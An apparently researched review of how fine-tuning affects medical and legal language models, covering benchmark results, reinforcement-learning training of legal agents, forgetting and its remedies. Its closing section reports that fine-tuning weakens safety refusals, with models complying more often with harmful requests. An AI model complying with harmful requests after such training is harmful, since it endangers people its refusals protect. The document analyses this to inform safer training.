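The most favourable recent evidence for fine-tuning comes from *Medmarks*, in which Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. They left out older medical models because their base models were outdated. The scores below are weighted win rates on tasks with checkable answers. They rank models against one another, so 0.5 doesn't mean that a model got half the questions right.

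| Medical model | Base model | Base model's score | Medical model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| AntAngelMed | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The MedGemma results are the most convincing because MedGemma improves on its base at both model sizes and on most of the benchmarks. They also agree with Buskila's exam results for the 4-billion-parameter model and its base. AntAngelMed's gain is less certain, since another table in the same paper lists scores of 0.489 for it and 0.487 for its base. Warner and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from Baichuan-M2's gain, because Baichuan-M2 learned to reason at length before answering and its base did not.

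Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its base model on these tasks but higher, 0.568 to 0.516, on open-ended ones, where judge models score written answers. Such scores depend heavily on the judge. When Ren and colleagues had two judges score identical answers to 500 HealthBench conversations, the scores were 0.247 and 0.420. *Medmarks* uses the same judges for both models, which removes most of this problem, though a judge may still score one model higher for a style it learned in training.

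*Medmarks* used one prompt per benchmark for all models, so some of the gains it reported from fine-tuning might shrink if each base model were given the prompt that suited it best. But its marking software accepted answers in several formats, so it was less likely to mark correct answers wrong for their formatting. Warner and colleagues had noticed that medical models ignored formatting instructions more often than other models did.

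Ren and colleagues also found that medical training usually improves scores on existing benchmarks. Twelve of the 13 medical models they tested had a higher average score than their base models, and the exception seemed to have faulty weights. They then built a harder test, MR-Bench, from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. The model receives a patient's diagnoses and history and must identify, from eight options, either the drugs missing from a prescription list or the procedures the patient needed. Some of the incorrect drug options would interact dangerously with the correct one.

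On MR-Bench, the benefit of medical training depended on the base model. All nine medical models built on Llama scored higher than their base model, with relative gains of 23% to 52%. MedGemma 4B, which had gained 17% on the existing benchmarks, scored 26.9% against its base model's 37.1%. The largest drop was in choosing procedures, from 50.4% to 32.4%. The general model Qwen3-8B again had the best average of the small models, at 43.6%, just ahead of the best medical model at 43.3%. Both were far behind OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which scored 64.1%.

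*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* tested medical training in German. The study continued pre-training three models on 7.3 million medical documents filtered from a German web collection, then blended each model's new weights with its old ones to restore its ability to follow instructions. The average score on four German-language tests rose from 49.7% to 56.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, from 59.1% to 65.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 71.9% to 74.9% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, though the last gain is small enough to be due to chance.

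Results differed more by model size for written answers. A judge model rated the medically trained Qwen model's answers above its base model's in 66% of comparisons, but at 24 billion weights it rated the base model higher. It also found fewer hallucinations and omissions in the 7-billion-weight models' answers after training, although the answers were longer. However, the small Mistral model mixed languages in 207 of its 216 answers after training, compared with 12 before, which would make it hard to use in a German hospital however much its exam scores had improved.

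Medical training can also help with images. *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 452 complex cases with scans and laboratory results. Two medical models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu, chose the right final diagnosis in 37.8% and 36.5% of cases, compared with 33.4% for their shared base, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The newer Qwen3-VL 8B scored 39.2% without medical fine-tuning.

### How developers train the newer medical models

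The models that Jeong and colleagues tested had mostly learned from articles, whereas newer ones usually combine several kinds of training. MedGemma, for example, had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, according to Ren and colleagues. For HuatuoGPT-o1, a stronger model checked the reasoning in the training examples, and reinforcement learning then rewarded good reasoning. AlphaMed's training used no examples of reasoning and only rewarded right answers to multiple-choice questions. AlphaMed had the best score on the hardest exam set in the survey, but it scored 29.4% on Chinese questions, well below its base model's 42.5%.

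Baichuan-M3, a model from February 2026, was designed to ask patients for missing information, reason consistently and hallucinate less. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes three stages of training, which combine reinforcement learning on separate tasks with learning from several teacher models. The developers report strong results on a hallucination version of HealthBench, but they acknowledge that rare, high-risk errors remain and that the model seldom ties its answers explicitly to medical sources. *Medmarks* compares the model with its base on overall performance, so it doesn't show how much of the low hallucination is due to the medical training.

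### Why the studies disagree

The quality of the base model explains a good part of the disagreement. HuatuoGPT-o1 has two versions, one built on Llama 3.1 and one on Qwen2.5, both trained with the same method. On MR-Bench, the training raised Llama's score from 28.5% to 37.3% but Qwen's only from 40.4% to 41.0%. The Llama version gained about 15 times as much but still scored lower. A stronger base model has less room to improve, so a large reported gain may come from a good training method or just from a weak base model.

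A second cause is that many newer medical models learn to reason during the same training that teaches them medicine. Learning to reason tends to improve medical scores by itself. Warner and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of general models usually beat the ordinary versions on medical benchmarks, except in the Ministral family. When a medical model that reasons beats a base model that doesn't, the result may be weak evidence that its medical training helped. Qwen3 30B, a general reasoning model of about Baichuan-M2's size, scored 0.559 on the tasks with checkable answers, slightly higher than Baichuan-M2.

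The evidence on model size is less consistent. In the German study and in *Medmarks*, smaller models gained more from medical training, but OpenBioLLM's small version lost much more than its large one on the journal cases. The same amount of training data may change a small model more, which could explain both the larger gains and the larger losses. Dorfner and colleagues suggest this as a reason larger models forget less, but say they can't confirm it with their data.

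*Tug of Watts* (2026) found the opposite pattern in the Qwen3 family, where the larger models gained most from fine-tuning. The 14-billion-parameter model's average on four groups of medical questions rose from 74.7% to 81.0%. However, its MedQA score after fine-tuning was only 72.3%, while Ren and colleagues measured 78.1% for the smaller Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, on a version of the test with an extra wrong option. The two studies must have run the models differently, perhaps by allowing different amounts of reasoning. The fine-tuning may therefore have recovered ability that the original model would have shown in a better test setup.

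Some medical models were trained on questions from the same exams used to test them. Clinical-Camel's training data included 4,000 MedQA questions, and Med42's included several exam sets. These questions came from the portions meant for training, so the test questions weren't necessarily among them, but the models' scores partly reflect training on that exam. Jeong and colleagues excluded such results from their comparison of models without further fine-tuning. Training on an exam doesn't guarantee a large gain on it, though. In the survey by Ren and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Med42 scored only about three points higher than its base model on MedQA, while its gain on hospital records was much larger.

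Contamination, where test questions get into the training data, is harder to detect. If the base model has seen the questions, a matched comparison is still fairly sound, because the medical model inherits the same advantage. If the questions entered during medical training, only the medical model benefits, and outsiders cannot check for this when the developer keeps the data secret, as OpenBioLLM's did. Contamination could explain why MedGemma gained on exams and lost on hospital records, but so could training aimed at exams.

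A better experiment would train two copies of one base model in the same way, one on medical material and the other on an equal amount of general material, and then test both on new questions, using the prompt that works best for each. That would separate the effect of the medical content from the effects of extra training and reasoning practice. The German researchers did part of this by also training on unfiltered text from the same web collection, and they report that selecting medical text made a difference. For the newer models trained by reinforcement learning, the equivalent control would be a copy rewarded for its answers to mathematics or general science questions.

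## Accuracy of fine-tuned legal models on test questions and long tasks

In law, fine-tuning had its clearest early success on narrow classification tasks. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 260 tasks that researchers had already done by hand for two databases of US court decisions, such as recording which side won or which area of law a case concerned. Llama 3 8B, a small general model, got 42.6% right, barely better than always giving the most common answer. After supervised fine-tuning on these tasks, it got 80.3%, while GPT-4 got 62.9% from a prompt alone. The training and test questions came from the same databases, so the model probably gained a good deal by learning how each database labels its cases. This helps researchers with thousands of cases to label, but it doesn't make the model a better legal adviser.

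Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) introduced SaulLM-7B, an early attempt at a general legal model. They continued the pre-training of Mistral 7B on about 30 billion tokens of legal text, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers. It scored 0.61 on a version of LegalBench, against 0.55 for Mistral's own chat version. On the Lawma tasks, however, it got only 34.4%, less than Mistral's 39.9%, so its broad legal training had not enabled it to label cases as those databases do. SaulLM-7B and Lawma are now outdated, because their base models date from 2023 and 2024 and general models have since become far better at legal work.

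### Harvey's changes of course

Harvey, the legal software company, started with a custom model, switched to rented general models, and later returned to training. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model for it on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of US case law. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that the model gave 83% more factual responses and that lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. OpenAI says the lawyers usually preferred them because they were longer and more complete. Completeness is useful, but longer answers also have more room for mistakes, as with Med-PaLM.

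A year later, Harvey (2025) announced that it was adding models from Anthropic and Google to the OpenAI models in its product. In less than a year, seven general models had overtaken Harvey's original system on BigLaw Bench, its own set of law-firm tasks. This shows how quickly general models can overtake a specialist system, but it is weaker evidence against the case-law model, because Harvey didn't say whether the original system had used that model. The seven models also ran inside Harvey's software, which its engineers had adapted to them.

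General models' scores rose from about 60% in 2024 to about 90% by early 2026, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). In one task, models must list the out-of-court statements that US evidence law doesn't treat as hearsay and, separately, those that are hearsay but that a court may still admit. Early models often mixed up the two lists or even reversed them, but most models now get them right.

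Once baseline legal reasoning was no longer the main obstacle, Harvey turned to tasks with many steps. It had pointed out that a system that completes 80% of the work at each of three steps finishes only about half of the work overall.

### Training GLM-5.1 on long tasks

Harvey wanted a model that could work through a client's files and produce a finished document. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) describes how the two companies used reinforcement learning to update all the weights of GLM-5.1, a general model with published weights. They tested the trained model on 180 held-out tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark.

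After training, GLM-5.1's rubric pass rate, the share of all checklist items satisfied, rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its all-pass rate, the share of tasks with every item satisfied, rose from 5.9% to 12.6%, second to Opus 4.8. The trained and untrained versions used the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results, so differences in the harness don't explain these gains. Applied Compute had also improved the harness, for example by repairing badly formed commands and reminding the model to save its work. Most models did better with the new harness, but GLM-5.1 stayed about the same until it was also trained.

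The six-point gain amounts to about 600 of the test's roughly 10,000 criteria. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* links about 500 newly satisfied criteria to three changes in behaviour:

| What the trained model did better | Criteria that changed from fail to pass |
|---|---|
| Gave exact figures instead of, say, rounding 1.9 to 2 | 243 |
| Always produced the required document | 185 |
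| Stopped inventing items or importing findings from outside the files | 70 |

None of these changes requires more knowledge of the law. The second may come from only a few tasks, since 185 criteria is about what three or four tasks contain. In one task, a memo on a proposed acquisition, the untrained model opened a spreadsheet that filled its working memory with 200,000 characters. It then wrote a faulty program to create the memo and looked for the result in the wrong folder. The untrained model satisfied 6.1% of the criteria, compared with 80.3% for the trained model.

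The fall in invented content is encouraging because the training did not explicitly penalize inventions. But the 70 criteria cover only inventions that affected something on the checklist.

### Partial credit and finished work

The trained GLM-5.1 looks excellent by one measure and poor by the other. If a model satisfied each of a task's $n$ criteria with probability $p$, independently of the rest, it would complete the whole task with probability $p^n$. For 50 criteria, this gives:

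| GLM-5.1 | Rubric pass rate | Predicted all-pass rate | Actual all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.3% | 0.04% | 5.9% |
| After training | 91.3% | 1.1% | 12.6% |

The trained model completed more than ten times as many tasks as predicted, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks. A model that never saves its document fails nearly every criterion, and one that misreads the main contract may get every conclusion based on that contract wrong. Differences in checklist length also contribute, because a short checklist is easier to satisfy in full.

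Training raised the number of tasks completed from about 11 to about 23 out of 180. The other 157 tasks had roughly 870 failed criteria, an average of five or six per task, down from nearly nine per failed task before training.

A law firm that reviews every draft can use the rubric pass rate to estimate how much its lawyers would have to add or correct. They would still have to check everything, since they wouldn't know where the five or six faults are. The all-pass rate is more relevant to a client with no lawyer to review the document. An all-pass rate of 12.6% means that about seven documents in eight would lack something the experts who wrote the checklist considered necessary.

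Neither rate distinguishes serious faults from minor ones. A memo that omits the deadline for suing fails its task, and so does one that is complete except for a rounded figure. The all-pass rate is also sensitive to grading errors. These checklists average about 55 criteria, so a judge that wrongly failed 1% of satisfied criteria, at random, would reject more than 40% of perfect documents. Applied Compute found that its judge, GPT-5 Mini, agreed with two stronger models on over 97% of the criteria on which those two agreed. That is accurate enough for a rubric pass rate but leaves an all-pass rate uncertain.

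### Tenet's reward and training loop

Harvey's next model, Tenet, had a reward designed partly to encourage complete work. Its base was Kimi K3, another general model with published weights, and the training tasks had the same structure as those in the Legal Agent Benchmark. Harvey describes the following loop:

1. The model receives a request of about 50 words, like one from a partner in a law firm, along with a folder of client files and tools for searching, reading and drafting.
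2. It works until it saves its finished documents, sometimes taking more than 1,000 turns. It makes eight separate attempts at each task.
3. A judge model, Kimi 2.6, grades each attempt against the task's checklist.
4. The reward combines the share of criteria satisfied with a term for the number of underlying legal issues solved. An attempt that satisfies every criterion earns a bonus.
5. The software compares the eight rewards and adjusts the LoRA weights to make the better attempts more probable. If the rewards are nearly tied, the judge grades the attempts again. A small extra term favours concise documents.

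Harvey built about 1,750 training tasks, and the work occupied about 150 GPUs for two months.

An invented example shows why the bonus matters. Suppose four attempts at a task satisfy 30, 40, 48 and 50 of its 50 criteria, and the bonus is 0.5. The table leaves out the other terms and gives each attempt's advantage, calculated like $A_i$ in the doxycycline example. A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable.

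| Criteria satisfied | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.60 | −1.52 | 0.60 | −1.09 |
| 40 | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.80 | −0.49 |
| 48 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 1.60 |

The bonus makes training encourage only the perfect attempt, when it would otherwise encourage the near miss almost as strongly. If no attempt is perfect, the bonus has no effect, so the share of criteria met is still needed to guide the model through hard tasks.

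### Tenet's results on tasks and on legal knowledge

Harvey reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out benchmark tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points. These figures imply that Tenet still failed about four-fifths of the tasks. On a related test of in-house contract work, which has only 50 tasks, the gain was 2 points, or one task.

In the main comparison, Harvey ran Tenet's test itself, with an added tool for declaring a task finished, but took Kimi K3's score from the testing company Vals, so the two scores are not perfectly comparable. Such differences can change scores a lot. On APEX Agents, a test of corporate legal work, Kimi K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5% just from running in Harvey's harness. Tenet also beat Kimi K3 on Redline Bench, a test of contract negotiation that it had not seen in training. That result is more convincing because Harvey used the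 test's standard harness.

Fine-tuning barely changed scores on legal knowledge. On hard questions from PRBench, a test of professional reasoning, Tenet met 36.8% of the criteria and Kimi K3 met 36.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores left plenty of room for improvement, so a ceiling effect can't explain the result. Harvey says performance also did not decline on LegalBench and two contract tests, and concludes that training can improve long legal work without affecting a model's knowledge of textbook law. These results support premise 2's claim about professional habits but give little support to its claim about missing knowledge.

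Harvey tested models on company acquisitions, where a model may have to search up to 80 million tokens of documents for risks. No model in an ordinary harness satisfied more than 43.8% of the criteria. GLM-5.2 satisfied 46.1% in a new harness that let it delegate reading to other model instances, and 60.1% after fine-tuning in that harness. Before fine-tuning, it had delegated too little of the reading.

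In another experiment, Harvey tried to put knowledge into a model's weights by training Qwen3.8-27B on a fictional law firm's past files. The model found relevant matters more often while processing 58% fewer tokens. But it also wrote itself a million tokens of notes, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

### How Thomson Reuters trained Thomson

Thomson, which Thomson Reuters released in August 2026, had much broader training than Tenet. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-397B, a general model that already followed instructions, and trained it in four stages:

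1. **Values.** They edited the weights to reduce one-sided answers on politically contested topics, then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. This produced an intermediate model called Snowdon and took about 210 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour.
2. **Continued pre-training.** This was the training on 200 billion tokens described earlier, after which the researchers blended the new weights with the old ones. It took about 36,000 GPU-hours.
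3. **Preference training.** The model trained on more pairs of answers, first on a wide range of questions and then on single steps of a research task. For example, a pair might favour searching for sources over answering from memory. This took about 1,000 GPU-hours.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised everyday professional questions and separate research steps, then complete legal research tasks. Rewards covered completeness, citations and other qualities. This took about 50,000 GPU-hours, including those for the judge models.

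A team of at most three dozen people did this within three months of its first experiments with the base model. Most of the project's $40 million paid for research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse.

### Thomson's legal scores

Chen and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and tools in the following tests. They also published scores for the base model and Snowdon, so readers can see where the gains arose.

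| Test | Base model | Snowdon | Thomson | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Finding drafting errors in contracts | 40.9 | 55.4 | 56.3 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
| US bar exam questions | 86.8 | 88.0 | 90.8 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Law school exam questions | 83.5 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 93.9 | 91.0 |
| Hard legal questions from PRBench | 29.2 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 29.3 |
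| Lawyers' everyday requests | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 55.5 |

Thomson scored higher than its base model on every test shown here except the law school exam, where the two were nearly equal. Across all ten legal categories, including some not shown here, Thomson averaged 78.4 and the base model averaged 73.3.

All of the improvement on LegalBench came before the legal pre-training began. Snowdon scored 82.8, and the remaining stages, which used about 400 times as many GPU-hours, lowered the score slightly. They did not help the smaller version of Thomson either, which scored 80.3 as a base model, 80.9 at the Snowdon stage and 79.9 at the end. Most of the large model's improvement in finding drafting errors also came at the Snowdon stage.

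It is unclear why training on values would raise a legal score. The expert-edited answers used at that stage included some on law, which may explain the gain, but a change in answer format could also be responsible. Harvey found that LegalBench's standard marking software rejects "the mark is fanciful" when the expected answer is just "fanciful". Chen and colleagues designed their grading to avoid such effects, but nobody has tested which explanation is right. Either way, the gain is poor evidence that training on Thomson Reuters' legal documents improved the model's legal reasoning.

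Scores changed differently on the long tasks. On Harvey's benchmark, the values stage lowered the score from 70.6 to 56.3, and the later stages raised it to 85.7. Of that 29.4-point rise, 14.3 points only recovered the earlier loss, so the net gain over the base model was 15.1 points. These scores are presumably rubric pass rates, since even the best models complete few whole tasks. The smaller Thomson model gained only 3.9 points over its base.

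Legal research reports showed the same fall and recovery. The base model's reports covered 0.82 of the required content, Snowdon's covered 0.71 and Thomson's covered 0.87. The scores for whether citations supported the claims were 0.85, 0.71 and 0.83 respectively. Thomson's reports were therefore more complete than the base model's but no better supported, although Chen and colleagues emphasise the improvement in citation support from Snowdon to Thomson.

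### Thomson against newer general models and extra computing

Thomson was competitive with general models from other companies but not clearly ahead of them. Its legal average was 78.4, compared with 78.3 for Opus 4.8. Among the large models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on LegalBench and the worst on Harvey's benchmark, so a model's results on short questions may be a poor predictor of its ability to finish a long task.

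GLM-5.2 is the strongest challenge to the argument for specialised models. It is a general model with published weights, released in June 2026, and its legal average was 78.1. A company could have obtained nearly the whole gain without any legal training by replacing Qwen3.5 with GLM-5.2. But Thomson Reuters could repeat its training on GLM-5.2, and the result might be better than either model.

Extra computation when answering a question can also replace some of the training. Chen and colleagues had the base model write three answers and then combine them into one. This raised its average score across four groups of tests by 6.1 points to 71.2, close to the 71.9 that Thomson scored with a single answer. Thomson gained 2.0 points from the same method. The method costs about four times as much per question, so the fine-tuned model would be much cheaper at high volume for about the same quality.

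Thomson Reuters's first published results, in July, included some tests on which Thomson used extra computing. LawNext lists Thomson's PRBench score as 35.2, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 33.3 and Opus 4.8 at 31.5, and notes that GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode. In the later technical report, Thomson scored 31.6, level with Opus 4.8. Thomson Reuters told LawNext that the extra computing had raised Thomson's overall average by only 0.2 points. That may be true, but on PRBench the difference was large enough to give Thomson a clear lead.

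### Which answers lawyers preferred

Thomson Reuters also had 35 attorney editors compare Thomson with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chen and colleagues asked the editors to write requests like those in their daily work, and 2,009 of these requests were legal. For each request, an editor saw one answer from Thomson and one from another system, without knowing which was which. On legal requests, the editors preferred Thomson's answer in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the other system, and the other system's answer in 26% to 33%.

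They also rated each answer separately. A "yes" counted as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0.

| Question about the answer | Thomson's lead over the five rivals, in points |
|---|---|
| Does it completely address the request? | 5.1 to 9.5 |
| Is it useful? | 5.7 to 9.1 |
| Is it easy to read and well structured? | 1.1 to 5.5 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| Is it legally sound? | −1.2 to 2.4 |

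The editors therefore preferred Thomson's answers mainly because they were more complete and useful. In 2024, lawyers gave a similar reason for preferring Harvey's case-law model. Completeness matters to clients because a missing warning can harm them as much as a false statement. But the ratings are little evidence that Thomson makes fewer legal errors than its rivals.

The test compared whole systems, in which Thomson's model used its legal databases and news feed and the rivals used web search. When the researchers removed Thomson's legal tools, editors preferred the full system on 57% of legal requests and the reduced one on 24%, so the tools account for a good part of its appeal. The researchers did not test the base model, so how much fine-tuning contributed is unknown.

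Thomson's scores for legal soundness ranged from 85.7 to 92.2, depending on which rival it faced. Where it scored 88, the editors must have rated between 12% and 24% of its answers less than fully sound. The figure would be 12% if all of those answers received "no" and 24% if all received "somewhat".

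## Abilities and safeguards that fine-tuning can weaken

A model can get better at law or medicine and worse at other things, such as writing code or refusing a dangerous request, because the same weights serve every task. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on the new examples. To a first approximation, the step changes the loss on an older task by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

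where $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ are lists of numbers that give how steeply each task's loss rises as each weight increases. Take a toy model with two weights, where $g_{\text{new}}$ is (3, 1), $g_{\text{old}}$ is (−2, 1) and $\eta$ is 0.01. The step lowers the new loss by about 0.10 and raises the old one by about 0.05, because the two tasks need the first weight to move in opposite directions. If the training data contain no examples of the older task, nothing corrects the damage.

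### Following instructions

Kardos-Nyheim's main worry about forgetting is that models lose the ability to follow instructions. For example, if a law firm asked a model to leave a client's name out of a note and the model included it, the firm would have to rewrite the note even if it was otherwise correct.

Kardos-Nyheim credits the research behind this claim to Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, but the reference leads to *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024). The mix-up may have arisen because Jiang and colleagues build on a paper about forgetting by Kotha and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues do make the claim, calling instruction-following the "main contributor" to forgetting, but their experiment did not involve medical or legal training.

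Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on six tasks in turn, including summarising, coding and arithmetic. They then tested its general knowledge by having it continue sentences such as "The capital city of Japan is" and follow instructions, such as choosing the number of the right option from a list. After training, average accuracy fell by 10.2 points on the instructions and rose by 1.9 points on the sentences. The model still had the knowledge but had become worse at using it as asked. When the researchers restored an internal signal associated with an instruction, the model could follow that instruction again, so they think fine-tuning mostly suppresses old skills instead of erasing them. However, choosing from a list is much simpler than keeping to a client's preferences.

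Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, ran a more relevant test. The researchers, most of them at Thomson Reuters, fine-tuned seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 80 billion weights on mixtures of general data with legal or medical data. They compared each model with its original version on 28 benchmarks. The relative changes after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture included:

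| Ability or habit | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the required content | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |

Only Llama got much worse at following instructions, and this was not the largest loss in any of the three families. The loss of content is worrying in fields where an omission can be the most harmful mistake, although shorter answers can be an improvement. All three families also got 5% to 8% worse at citing, mainly because they named the wrong source more often.

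Standard benchmarks can miss abilities that fine-tuning weakens. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on general knowledge and instruction following, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

In a comparison under matched conditions, supervised fine-tuning reduced scores by 12.7% on average, far more than the 2.7% reduction from training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training Llama on such pairs after supervised fine-tuning shrank its loss in instruction-following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

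### Remedies for forgetting

The oldest remedy is replay, mixing general examples into the new training data so that the loss also covers older abilities. Chen and colleagues included general text in Thomson's continued pre-training, and later used pairs of answers on mathematics, safety, science, instructions and several languages to repair what earlier training stages had weakened. The choice of replay data matters. In trials on small models, replacing a public dataset with a more carefully selected one raised coding scores by 5.4 points.

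Replaying general training data does not reliably prevent forgetting. When Thede and colleagues replaced the whole legal mixture with the same amount of general training data, some abilities declined less than they had with the legal mixture, and others declined more. Much of the forgetting therefore seems to come from further training itself, whatever its subject.

A second approach limits how far the weights can move. One version adds a penalty to the loss:

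$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how strongly the model's output depends on weight $i$, so changing an important weight incurs a larger penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's overall strength. Low learning rates, short training runs and LoRA are simpler ways to restrict changes to the weights, but they also restrict what the model learns. In *CapTrack*, higher LoRA ranks led to larger gains on legal tasks and more forgetting. Chen and colleagues found much the same in their early trials.

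Developers can also merge the model with its earlier version after training:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the merged model keeps 30% of the change to each weight. Thede and colleagues used a more selective form of merging and found the same trade-off as with LoRA. Chen and colleagues got a better result by training aggressively and then merging. Their best models kept only a small part of the change and, after the same later training, beat more cautiously trained models on both legal and general tests.

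The two studies merged models at different points in training, which may explain why their results disagree. Thede and colleagues merged models after supervised fine-tuning and tested them immediately, while Chen and colleagues merged after continued pre-training and then trained further. The German medical study, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, also merged after continued pre-training. Merging restored part of the lost ability to follow instructions. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model kept its new medical knowledge, at least in this case, with an average medical score of 64.9% before the merge and 65.3% after it.

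### Thomson's scores outside law

Thomson is a good test of these remedies because its developers used most of them and published scores for the base model, Qwen3.5-397B. Chen and colleagues write that their approach resulted in "almost completely eliminating the forgetting problem", with mild forgetting only in coding. The overall average rose from 73.0 to 78.5. Scores rose in 20 of the 25 rows in their main table and fell in five. The table below includes all five declines, along with scores for Snowdon, the intermediate model after the training on values.

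| Test | Base model | Snowdon | Thomson | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | +45.8 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 | +22.3 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 | +5.8 |
| Several languages | 77.6 | 74.2 | 78.4 | +0.8 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 | −0.9 |
| General factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 | −2.5 |
| Adversarial safety tests | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 | −2.5 |
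| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | −4.0 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | −6.4 |

These losses don't show in the overall average, which gives 24 tests equal weight and leaves out the adversarial safety tests because they could not be run fairly on other companies' closed models. Political neutrality and long documents account for about half of the rise in the average, and the average gain on the other 22 tests is just under 3 points. The gain on long documents is odd because it appeared during the training on values. The smaller Thomson's base model already scored 73.8 on that test, so the large base model's 53.0 may partly reflect a problem with the test run.

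The fall in robustness is the most serious for lawyers. The robustness row combines two legal tests. The first measures whether models notice missing facts, and Thomson improved on it, from 52.7 to 57.9. In the second, a user orders the model to draft an argument that relies on an overruled case, and the model should refuse or explain why the case can't be used. If the row is a simple average of the two, the score on the second test fell from about 81 for the base model to 33 for Snowdon, and recovered only to about 63 for Thomson. A junior lawyer who didn't know that the case had been overruled would be less likely to find out from Thomson than from the base model.

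The loss in factuality is smaller and harder to trace to particular tests. Thomson scored 54.4 on recalling facts, against 54.1 for its base model, and detected contradictions between documents equally well. The decline must therefore come from the other factuality tests, including one of whether a model indicates that a document doesn't contain the answer. The coding loss may be partly chance, because the clearest drop was about five tasks on a test of only 89.

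Kardos-Nyheim calls the instruction-following score the clearest evidence that the company specialised the model without narrowing it. The score rose overall, but Thomson scored lower than the base model (89.9 against 91.4) on one of its two component tests, in which a program checks whether the answer obeys each instruction. The team had also monitored examples from both tests during training, so the results are weaker evidence than results from tests the team had set aside.

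Most of the losses first appeared in Snowdon, before the legal training, and later stages partly repaired them. The smaller Thomson scored higher than its base on both factuality and robustness. Legal training therefore does not inevitably cause these losses, though Thomson's remedies fixed less than its developers suggest in their summary.

### Weakened refusals

Developers train general models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with hurting someone. Fine-tuning changes the weights that refusals depend on, and medical or legal training data usually consist of helpful answers, with few refusals to reinforce the behaviour. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning data could weaken refusals. In 2024, *MedSafetyBench* found that medical models were more likely than general ones to comply with harmful medical requests.

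More recent results suggest that the effect persists but varies widely in size. When Thede and colleagues trained models on pairs of legal and general answers, refusals of unsafe requests fell by 7.1% in Llama models and 1.1% in Qwen models. Refusals fell further when the models were trained only on general data, so the drop was not specific to legal material.

Thomson had a larger loss and then a recovery. Chen and colleagues ran 11,167 safety cases on each model, covering privacy and unreliable information as well as harmful requests. On harmful content and misuse, the base model passed 93.4% of cases with its reasoning mode on, Snowdon passed 74.8% and Thomson 91.2%. Snowdon's fall of nearly 19 points is hard to dismiss, but small differences mean little because a judge model scored the answers and nobody checked its labels against human ones.

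Training on values weakened safeguards, possibly because the model learned to answer more readily in general. The researchers designed this stage to make the model answer politically contested questions openly, and they removed machine-written training answers that refused or deflected. They didn't test this explanation.

In the developers' earlier evaluation of the values stage, which covered both sizes of model, refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points. In the larger safety test, the large model fell 14 points in the harmful-content category with reasoning off, as it was in the earlier evaluation. A short refusal test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles harder cases.

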